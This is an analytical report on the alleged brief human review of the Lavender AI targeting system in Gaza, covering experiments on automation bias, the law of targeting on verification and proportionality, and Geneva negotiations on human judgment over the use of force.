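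The Guardian says its checks included leaked classified documents and detailed verification of specific strikes. It could publish any of this material that concerns how officers confirmed targets, with identifying details removed. It could also state how many of the 24 interviewees took part in final authorisation and which of the film's claims came from them.

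## What experiments show about brief human review

B. used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man. Logs from Lavender could show how long officers spent on each name, but not how well they could have judged in that time whether the target was a militant. Researchers have run several experiments on comparable tasks, some with simulated strikes. None reproduces the conditions the officers describe, and the results are mixed.

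### How much a person can judge in seconds

Whether a few seconds is long enough for a reviewer depends mostly on the evidence available. Comparing photographs of two strangers takes little time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite studies in which people with no time limit usually decided in five or six seconds. In another study they cite, accuracy was about 60 per cent when people saw the faces for a fifth of a second, and close to 90 per cent when they had two seconds or as long as they liked.

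Twenty seconds would be ample time for a comparison like that. An officer reading at a typical 240 words a minute could also read about 80 words. He could get through a short summary and notice that the man was a firefighter, or that his identity number didn't match the operative's, but he couldn't read the transcripts of several calls and work out who was using the phone.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

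Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) contrast it with algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the advice despite evidence that it deserves trust.

Automation bias can be worse when an aid is consistently accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with such an aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

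One possible reason is that most of a reviewer's objections would be mistaken, even if his quick impressions were usually right. If 90 names on a list of 100 are correct and his impressions are right 70% of the time, he will doubt seven of the ten wrong names but also 27 of the 90 right ones. Only about one in five of his doubts will be justified. If he learns how each case turned out, he will conclude that he is usually wrong when he disagrees with the machine, and he may stop objecting. Superiors who want more targets will also see him as rejecting 27 militants to exclude seven people who are not militants.

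His objections would still raise the list's precision from 90 to about 95 per cent. But the officers who spoke to Abraham reportedly didn't learn how such cases turned out.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students and then 423 adults online in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

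The robot's answers were random. When they differed from the participants' own, the students reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications and the online group reversed 67.3 per cent. The students' initial identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their final ones were right only 53.8 per cent of the time when the robot's answer differed. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is below chance.

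Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless. It disagreed with them in six rounds out of 12, but even a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a student who was right 72 per cent of the time in about four. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but nobody told them their scores.

People who were unsure and couldn't look at the evidence again usually deferred to the AI, even though the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. This is the result that applies best to Gaza, but remembering a symbol is very different from assessing intelligence, and the students weren't under pressure to find more targets. Participants were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they were more resistant to advice to kill than to advice to hold fire.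 Every name on Lavender's list was a recommendation to attack someone, so officers might have resisted its advice more than these averages suggest.

### Shorter and longer looks

Hua and colleagues varied how long people could look at the evidence in an experiment unrelated to the use of force. They asked 129 adults in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then answered again with no time limit. The researchers told participants how accurate the system was. It was right 92.3 per cent of the time, close to the 90 per cent in the military's sample from Lavender.

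With the system's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but they would have scored 92.3 per cent by accepting every verdict. They overruled many correct verdicts, and most failed to correct the system when it was wrong. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing the verdict cut their accuracy by 44 per cent of its original level after a two-second look, 45 per cent after five seconds and 31 per cent after ten. A longer look may help, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

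This finding gives some support to the officers who defended the automatic use of Lavender's lists, because the human reviewers made a good system's results worse. However, the participants risked nothing by being wrong, and they had only the photographs that the software had already compared. An analyst who finds out a man's job, or listens to a call in the original Arabic, may learn something that was not used in the rating.

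### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Some of those changes were corrections, so the figure isn't an error rate.

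Experience with AI made a modest difference. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25 per cent for those with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Skill at the task had a similar effect. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

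The experiment is a weak guide to what trained analysts would do, because most participants could barely do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing.

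The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the researchers say they can't prove it. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public group only 52 per cent. Some members of the public may not have tried very hard. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment can't fully account for effort.

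The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets playing five rounds each, with advice in 44 per cent of them, gives about 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. If so, the 8.3 per cent figure also somewhat understates how often cadets gave way when incorrect AI advice contradicted them.

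### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

Rejecting a system's good advice can be as deadly as accepting its bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The study with the most relevant participants, "Black Box Warfare", also found distrust. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

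In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a recommendation system. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

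The finding that participants preferred human advice is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But people who prefer human advice can still approve too many of the machine's targets. Suppose human officers and a machine each recommended 100 targets, of which only 50 were sound, and participants approved 80 of the officers' targets and 70 of the machine's. They would show algorithm aversion and still have approved at least 20 bad targets from the machine. Neither Schneier nor Shereshevsky mentions a test of whether participants noticed wrong identifications, or says how long participants had to decide.

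The aversion was also strongest when participants knew that many civilians might die. B. approved names before anyone estimated the collateral damage, so he lacked the information that made soldiers in the experiment most cautious. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew they were being studied, as a commenter on Schneier's blog suggested.

### What improved the review

Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which researchers reduced overtrust by making people think analytically before they relied on the AI. A similar measure in targeting would require the reviewer to form his own view before seeing the machine's. Participants in the drone, face and aircraft experiments did answer first, and many still deferred to the machine. B. started from Lavender's answer, so these experiments may understate how readily an officer in his position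 would defer.

Explanations have a more uncertain effect. "Black Box Warfare" found that they reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But according to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. The same review found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's output independently, which requires other evidence.

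Tiredness is also a problem for people who work long shifts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Participants relied on automatic cues to a reasonable degree, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

### Deferring and being unable to check

Reviewers who accept a wrong answer are deferring to the machine only if they have the evidence in view. Without it, even a sceptical reviewer can't find the error. In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiments, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In some of the harder rounds, one of the features was hidden, so they couldn't tell whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues therefore left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias.

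| Review | Time with the evidence | Quality of the machine's advice | Could the reviewer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 0.65 seconds per photograph | Random | Only from memory |
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 92.3% right | Only from memory |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | 7 or 10 seconds | Right or wrong at random | Yes, in the easier rounds |
| B.'s account of the check | About 20 seconds in all | 90% right in the military's sample | Only whether the target was a man |

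B.'s account mainly describes a reviewer who could not check the names Lavender gave him. Training him to be more suspicious of Lavender would have led him to reject more names, but it would not have helped him choose which ones to reject.

B. could presumably have asked for the intelligence behind a rating, but the military reportedly did not require it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this problem from automation bias. If operators trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because an army's procedures call for it, they write, the cause is a decision by senior officers. They also think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. That fairly corrects some retellings, but it doesn't contradict B.'s account of how he approved names.

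A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, similarly distinguishes automation bias, in which alternatives are "present but discounted", from cases in which "options never appear at all". According to the commentary, institutions that value speed over deliberation are to blame. Two accidents involving the Patriot missile in 2003 fit that diagnosis. Horowitz and Kahn write that errors in the missile's automated systems contributed to the accidents, which killed three people, and that established practice had been to default to the automated settings.

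Automation bias may still explain part of what happened in Gaza. Some officers who could have opened a file may not have done so because they trusted the rating. Researchers could separate this bias from the effects of limited time and access by giving intelligence officers realistic files with known errors, and varying both the time allowed and whether the officers can open the underlying intelligence. If officers with ten minutes and no access caught no more errors than officers with 20 seconds, extra time alone would not have fixed the review that B. describes.

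## Whether a check of seconds can satisfy the law of targeting

The laws of war require an army to make a serious effort to find out whom it is attacking, but not to be right every time, so a check can miss most errors and still be lawful. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### The rules

| Rule | Article | What an attacker must do |
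|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51(2) | Attack fighters and military objectives, never civilians |
| Direct participation | 51(3) | Attack a civilian only while he takes a direct part in hostilities |
| Doubt | 50(1) | Treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | Refrain from an attack if the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |
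| Constant care | 57(1) | Take constant care in military operations to spare civilians |
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian |
| Cancellation | 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not a military one |

Israel has not joined the treaty, so these articles do not bind it as treaty law. It is still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, counts distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack as custom. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls the duty to verify "likely" custom, both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. The duty therefore probably applies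 in Gaza however lawyers classify the war.

In a 2006 judgment on the targeted killing of civilians who take part in fighting, Israel's Supreme Court accepted the rule on direct participation as customary law. It also held that the military needs thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activities before attacking him. The military now also claims the right to attack members of Hamas's military wing because they are members, whatever they are doing at the time. If membership alone is enough, correct identification matters even more, because the military doesn't have to observe a man doing anything hostile before attacking him.

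The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established as custom, and states disagree about how much doubt triggers it. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Some such limit seems unavoidable, since an army that had to rule out every doubt could hardly attack anyone out of uniform. But even under Britain's narrow reading, a commander must assess the information before setting the presumption aside.

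None of these rules sets a minimum time. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and Andersin writes that it remains unclear how long a reviewer must spend on a recommendation. A twenty-second check is therefore not unlawful in itself. An officer who has followed an operative for weeks may need only five seconds to confirm that he is the man on the screen, while an analyst could spend an hour on a file without noticing that someone else now has the phone. Legality depends on how much the military had established about the man by the time it attacked.

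### How a short check could be lawful

The Israeli military says its directives require an independent examination, so it has not defended a 20-second check. A legal defence of the practice B. described has to draw on arguments that lawyers and officials made for other purposes.

One is that verification need not happen all at once. Wolf notes that Israel, among others, has argued for taking the broader targeting process into account. He himself divides the use of a recommendation system into stages at which an army can reduce the risk of attacking a civilian:

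1. The military decides which people it may lawfully attack, such as active members of a particular armed group.
2. It chooses a method for sorting people, such as software or analysts who read files.
3. It chooses the features on which the sorting will depend.
4. The software or the analyst places each person inside or outside the target group.
5. Officers identify and locate the person.

An army that has been careful at the first four stages could reasonably leave less for the last officer to do. Nobody expects a pilot to reinvestigate the man whose house he is about to bomb. Wolf argues that precautions must apply at every stage and that human oversight remains essential, and he stops short of defending a 20-second check. He uses the reported accounts of Lavender as an illustration without vouching for them.

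The defence can also point to the circumstances of October 2023, when Israeli intelligence did not know who most of Hamas's members were. Analysts were scarce, and spending more time on junior operatives would have left them less time to look for commanders who might be planning another attack. Because feasibility includes military considerations, a court would have to give these constraints some weight.

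The law also judges an officer by what he could reasonably have known. Andersin quotes the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which asked in 2003 what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected. That case concerned proportionality, but a similar standard makes sense for verification. Geairon (2026) writes in *Deciding under algorithms* that proportionality and precaution both depend on what people can reasonably anticipate when they decide. The death of a wrongly identified man therefore doesn't by itself prove a violation.

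Finally, software may make fewer mistakes than people. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises the claim that such systems could reduce human error and limit civilian harm, but describes it as hard to reconcile with evidence from recent wars. Suppose hurried analysts classify 80 per cent of names correctly and the software 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 names, the analysts would wrongly mark 200 people and the software 100, so an officer who insisted on using the analysts' list would put more civilians in danger.

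William Boothby, a legal scholar whom Andersin cites, suggests that an army with facial recognition may have a duty to use it, because the army must do everything feasible to verify a target. The same reasoning could apply to a good rating system. But it supports using the software alongside analysts, not in place of them, since "everything feasible" includes both if both are available. The comparison in the example also can't be made for Gaza, because the military has never published an error rate for its analysts.

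### What a man's sex does not verify

Andersin makes the most detailed case against the reported check. If officers reviewed targets this way "even occasionally", she writes, it raises serious legal concerns. The officer would have been checking the person's gender instead of whether the military could lawfully attack that person. In her view, a proper review requires the officer to know which sources the recommendation is based on, look for more information if necessary, and then determine the person's legal status. She recommends slowing the process down and perhaps restricting the use of such systems where many civilians are present.

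She also counts all 3,700 people who would be wrongly marked at a 10 per cent error rate as unlawfully targeted, which assumes that the military attacked everyone on the list. No source reports that it did, and an attack is not unlawful merely because it was a mistake. Her argument is stronger without the calculation, because by the officers' account the military knew that about one name in ten was wrong and then kept only a check that could not find most of those names.

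Wolf describes the aim of verification as reducing the probability that an army attacks a civilian by mistake. Listening for a man's voice did not reduce that probability for most of the errors the officers described, and listening for ten minutes would not have reduced it either.

Andersin also applies the duty of constant care to the people who build and maintain the software, and argues that it may require them to use representative training data and to keep checking it during a war. She cites a 2021 assessment of that year's Gaza campaign, which found that the Israeli military lacked data to teach its algorithms what is *not* a target. One would expect this weakness in a system trained on known militants and a population nobody had classified. However, the assessment predates the war, and Andersin does not show that it was about Lavender. She accepts that lawyers have not settled how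 the duty applies to such systems.

### Likeness as proof

Andersin points out that software which rates people by their likeness to known militants can find correlations but can't establish causes. It may detect that a man calls three members of Hamas every week without showing whether he is passing on orders or selling them bread.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock says that the rating gives the probability of "membership in or closeness to" militant groups. An army may legally attack a fighter, but it may not attack someone just for being close to him. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines membership more narrowly than Israel does. Its 2009 guidance counts as members of an armed group only people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. Under that definition, Hamas employees who merely communicate with fighters would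 not count as members.

A high rating has some value as evidence, but it is poor proof of membership if nobody then adds evidence about the particular man. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for limits on autonomous weapon systems, invokes the presumption of civilian status in its criticism of Lavender, while accepting that a human decides to strike. The presumption is strongest when a man's rating is the only evidence against him.

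Woodcock and Rehak reach the broadest legal conclusion. According to Netzpolitik's introduction to the interview, their paper explains why using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. In their description, someone sets a threshold and everyone above it becomes a target. If that is correct, whoever sets the threshold also roughly decides how many civilians the military will target by mistake, and no officer later corrects the result.

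Their conclusion therefore depends on the claim, which the military disputes, that being above the threshold was enough to make someone a target. If analysts examined each person independently, the threshold would only have determined whose files they opened. Woodcock also says that the military describes Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants, but the military's published statements call it a database.

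### Verification that was feasible but skipped

In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that states increasingly turn to proportionality and accept a certain level of civilian harm, when the law first requires them to take more time-consuming precautions. Their essay is about AI in targeting generally, including in Iran, and mentions Lavender only in passing.

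The reported procedure for junior operatives closely fits their description. After the male/female check, the next thing anyone had to consider was how many other people would die. But until someone establishes that the target is a militant, there is no known military advantage to weigh against those deaths.

This argument assumes that the military could have done more, and there is good evidence that it could, at least in some places. Some units reportedly confirmed a man only after overhearing him talk about his role in the military wing, and several hours sometimes passed between an alert and the bombing. Andersin cites an Israeli official who said in 2023 that a process that had taken hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". If a few minutes of review were normal before the war, it is hard to see why the military could manage only seconds during it.

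The duty to verify applies to the attacks an army chooses to make, so an army with too few analysts to verify 400 targets a day can attack fewer. The best defense of the brief checks is that the analysts had more urgent work. That may well have been true, and an army is entitled to set priorities, but a shortage of staff is a much better excuse for soldiers under fire, who can't postpone the decision, than for officers planning to bomb a junior operative at home. The sources themselves said such a man wasn't worth the time, which is a judgment about his importance more than about whether the check was possible.

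### Limits fixed by category

The reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative raises a different legal problem. Andersin argues that a predetermined number cannot establish whether an attack is proportionate, because the attacker must weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack. Fifteen civilian deaths might be excessive to kill a man who guards a warehouse but not to kill one who is about to fire a rocket at a crowded town.

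The law leaves commanders considerable room for judgment. Andersin cites a 2020 study in which academic and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life. An army may also use a number to decide how senior the approving officer must be, and the military says its own rules work this way. The legal objection applies only if, as Abraham's sources say, officers treated the number as permission and nobody weighed the individual strike.

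Uncertainty about a man's identity should also affect this assessment. Suppose again that an operative is at home in only 72 of every 100 strikes. If 15 civilians die in each strike, about 21 civilians die for each operative killed. The law sets no ratio, so neither figure determines whether the strikes were lawful. But an officer who weighs 15 deaths against the certain death of an operative overstates what the strike is likely to achieve.

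### A relative's old phone

B. said that the most common mistake involved phones that operatives had passed on. In an invented example, Yusuf belongs to Hamas's military wing and has used the same phone for two years. In the second week of the war he gives it to his brother Karim, a baker. Lavender gives Yusuf a high rating because of his past calls. An officer listens to a recent call, hears a man's voice and approves the target. That evening the phone's location shows it is at the home Karim shares with his wife and four children, and the air force bombs the house.

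Nobody in this case meant to attack a civilian. The military was entitled to attack Yusuf, and Lavender had classified him correctly. The mistake happened at the last of Wolf's stages, when officers had to identify and locate their intended target. This is a serious problem for the argument that earlier steps can make up for a short check, because even excellent work at those steps could not have revealed that Yusuf would later give his phone away.

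What should a reasonable officer have looked at? He was already listening to the call, so the obvious step was to compare the voice with an older recording of Yusuf. If he had no recording, he could have checked:

- what name the other person on the call used
- whether the phone had recently begun to spend its nights at a different address
- whether it had stopped calling Yusuf's usual contacts and started calling a flour supplier
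- whether a recent photograph or another source that did not depend on the phone placed Yusuf in the house

The officer would not have needed to do all of this. If the phone's pattern of use had not changed and a reliable informant had seen Yusuf enter the house an hour earlier, he could reasonably have believed that Yusuf was the target. If the man inside turned out to be Karim, his death would be a terrible mistake, but probably not a breach of the duty to verify. The deaths of his wife and children would still raise the question of whether the attack was proportionate.

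An officer who checked only the speaker's sex could not have told one brother from the other. If any of the other checks was practically possible, he or the people who designed the procedure failed to do everything feasible. B.'s account rules out the most plausible defence, that nobody knew phones changed hands so often, because he says that it happened often.

### Whether a known error rate changes the answer

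A 10 per cent error rate doesn't by itself settle whether the checks were lawful. The treaty sets no maximum error rate, and files prepared by careful analysts may also be wrong one time in ten. If the military had done everything feasible and one name in ten was still wrong, it would have a respectable argument that the law permits the remaining risk. The main obstacle to that argument would be the presumption of civilian status, and whether it succeeded would depend on how much doubt a state thinks triggers the presumption.

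If the military knows the error rate and could reduce it with a feasible check, however, continuing without that check breaches the duty to verify. The duty concerns what the attacker does before a strike, so the breach extends to strikes on people whom Lavender had marked correctly. An officer who approves a strike on Yusuf without finding out who has the phone has failed to verify his target, even if Yusuf still has it.

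Knowing the cause of the errors matters even more than knowing the rate. An officer who knows only that one name in ten is wrong has reason to worry about every name but doesn't know what to look for. If he also knows that many of the errors come from borrowed phones, he can look for signs that a phone was borrowed. Geairon, writing about damage to power and water networks, argues that AI tools raise the level of diligence the law expects because they allow people to foresee more. Her reasoning also applies here, since a military that has measured its errors can't later describe them as unforeseeable.

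An army that never tested its software would be in no better legal position, because using an untested system to choose whom to kill would itself be hard to reconcile with constant care. The military was right to test Lavender, but according to the officers, it then treated the result as a reason to check less.

An individual officer may not have known any of this. Andersin notes that the law neither specifies how much technical training commanders need nor ensures that they know a system's error rate. But the duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which could include the people who approved the automatic use of the lists. They knew the sample result, and they decided what officers like B. had to check.

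Breaching the duty is not automatically a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The Lieber Institute essay takes the stricter view that possibly reckless reliance on AI does not absolve commanders, and that mistakes that harm civilians could amount to war crimes. A prosecutor would have to show much more than haste to convict an officer who sincerely believed he was bombing Yusuf.

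### Conclusions on each account

| Conclusion | If the officers' testimony is true | On the military's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a man's sex was not enough | Yes, if more was feasible | Yes, because its directives required an independent examination |
| The military breached the duty to verify junior operatives | Very probably, at least in some units | Not established; it depends on what the analysts examined |
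| Officers failed to assess proportionality | Yes, where nobody weighed the individual strike | No, because commanders assessed each strike |
| The military had to keep its data accurate | Yes | Yes; it says it updates and verifies the data |
| Every strike on a wrongly marked person was a crime | No | No |

The two sides agree more about the law than their public dispute suggests. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) summarises the military's explanation that analysts verify whether each target meets the criteria in international law and internal directives. If they did, Lavender could be a lawful aid. But if an officer approved a man as a target after confirming only that he was male, the officer fell short of the military's own standard. That conclusion does not depend on the testimony, but without the testimony there is much less evidence that officers behaved this way.

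Human Rights Watch, which relies less on the officers, found that four of the military's digital tools use faulty data and inexact approximations, and that this creates a risk of breaking the rules on distinction and precautions. This risk can exist even if the military follows its directives, because an analyst may examine a target conscientiously and still rely on an old address.

Other critics claim more than the testimony can support. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg of King's College London says that trust in the technology allows the army to "coldly sign off on the systematic targeting of a civilian population". Careless identification can kill many civilians, but choosing civilians as targets is a different violation and requires different evidence.

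Geairon points out that assessing such decisions afterwards depends on tracing how people interpreted and weighed their information. In a case like Karim's, investigators would need to know whether anyone compared the voices. If the file records only a rating and the word "male", the military would have little evidence that anyone did.

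## How the reports were used in debates on human judgment rules

Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing weapons that attack without a human decision. The officers who spoke to Abraham described a different problem, in which a person approved every name but had almost nothing to base the approval on. A human judgment requirement is a rule that people must exercise real judgment over a use of force, not merely be present. It would address the problem the officers described only if it covered systems that recommend targets, and most existing rules and drafts cover only weapons.

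### Why Lavender falls outside the drafts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on the elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, describes such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

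Lavender identified people and arguably selected them, but it couldn't attack anyone, and an officer intervened by approving each name. The definition sets no standard for that intervention, so listening for a man's voice for 20 seconds counts as much as reviewing the file for an afternoon.

An earlier version of the definition had left out the word "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, explains that the chair put the word back. He tried to meet concerns that it would narrow the definition by adding that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. If Lavender had been able to fire, the fact that officers chose its threshold would therefore not have exempted it from the definition.

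At the group's last session, in September 2026, the chair also explained for the record how to read the final definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said it depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. Suppose a drone can find and attack people on a list, but a soldier must press a button before each attack. If the drone also works with the button switched off, the chair's reading seems to cover it. But if an officer approves names on one computer and the air force later sends an aircraft, as reportedly happened in Gaza, no single system can both find and attack people, so an army could build the process from separate parts and stay outside the definition.

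The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules, but they would still not cover attacks that a person approves after a cursory check. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapon systems whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ban would plainly cover a weapon that bombed everyone above Lavender's threshold without human approval. It would no longer apply if an officer listened for a man's voice before approving each attack, although this check would spare few of the people whom the software had wrongly marked.

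Some international declarations cover more than weapons, including an American-led political declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI and the documents from a series of summits on the same subject. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that they go no further than "responsibility", a concept so abstract that it may obscure the duties states already have.

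### Three phrases and the 20-second check

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase that also appears in the title of a November statement, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The US Department of Defense prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of its Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The expert group's December 2025 draft combines the two ideas in "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

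| Phrase | Does it reach a system like Lavender? | Would the reported check satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Yes, as Human Rights Watch uses it; the ICRC proposals of August 2026 cover only autonomous weapon systems | No, because officers did not have to see any evidence |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Only if Lavender counts as part of a weapon system, and the directive binds only American forces | Arguable, because "appropriate" sets no minimum |
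| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | No | No, because nobody had to assess whether the man was a lawful target |

For Human Rights Watch, "meaningful" means in part that systems must work at a speed and scale "within the cognitive capacities of users", and that decisions to use force must be deliberative and informed. The reported check does not make the decision informed, however long it lasts. It comes closer to meeting the requirement on cognitive capacity, because recognising a man's voice is easy and B. managed dozens of names a day. An army could therefore comply with a rule against overloading reviewers by giving them a trivial task.

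The American wording requires weapons to be designed to *allow* commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Lavender might have met this requirement, since an officer could presumably have opened the intelligence behind a rating. The reported failure was in the procedure, under which officers were not told to do so. A defender could also point to the judgment of the commanders who set the threshold and those who approved the strikes, but according to the officers, none of them asked whether the particular man was a militant.

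The directive covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and the functions of those weapons that alert the operator to possible targets. It therefore comes closer to covering Lavender than the Geneva draft does, but one could still argue that an intelligence database in an office is not part of any weapon.

The expert group's draft is more specific. It would require a human to assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It would also require states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. If these provisions covered Lavender, an approval based on the target's sex would not meet the requirement for a legal assessment.

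Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered during the September session, welcomed a paragraph ensuring that only a human could change a system's target and mission parameters. The officers say that people did change Lavender's threshold and lowered it when targets ran short, so requiring a human to make that decision would have done little to prevent a bad one.

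The December draft would also give states a duty to prevent and mitigate automation bias, but only for weapons that act without an operator's intervention. The duty would not cover an army whose officers approve names from a list all day, even though they have far more occasions to defer to a machine.

### Who cited the accounts from Gaza

The best opening for rules on recommendation systems in 2026 was a separate UN process under General Assembly resolution 80/58, which concerns military AI in general. States and other participants met in Geneva in June for informal exchanges under the resolution. Human Rights Watch prepared its briefing for that meeting and deliberately left out autonomous weapon systems, for which it wants a separate treaty.

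The Human Rights Watch briefing uses the 20-second check as an example of automation bias, but a problem it describes elsewhere, procedural opacity, fits better. Procedural opacity means that users can't question an output because they lack time, training or a process for doing so. By B.'s account, he had nothing with which to test the machine's recommendation.

Its main demand is an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had ensured, among other things, that the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, that they do not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights, and that life-and-death decisions are not in effect automated. It also calls on states to disclose what role AI plays in their use of force.

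The moratorium's effect depends on how "the basis" is interpreted. The Israeli military could claim that it already complies, because it says nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he is in Lavender. If the moratorium covers every targeting decision to which AI contributes, it would also stop an analyst from using software to find the one call in which a man reveals that he is a baker.

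In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey cite the same accounts to argue that people can remain in the process in name only. Shoker used to lead the geopolitics team at the AI company OpenAI, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. Dorsey also co-wrote the Lieber Institute and Perry World House essays, so the three publications are not independent sources.

Later accounts changed the story slightly. Shoker and Dorsey write that some soldiers reportedly "had only 20 seconds" to validate a target, while B. said that 20 seconds was what he spent. Human Rights Watch places the check "before a strike", although tracking, a civilian estimate and a commander's decision still came between the check and the strike. These changes affect the remedy. If a superior had imposed a 20-second limit, the obvious answer would be to lift it, but extra time would have gone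 unused if officers only had to listen for a man's voice.

The ICRC's August paper is about autonomous weapon systems and does not mention Gaza. The ICRC was interested in recommendation systems before Abraham's Lavender article came out. A month earlier, in March 2024, it and the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law, published a report on AI in decisions to use force.

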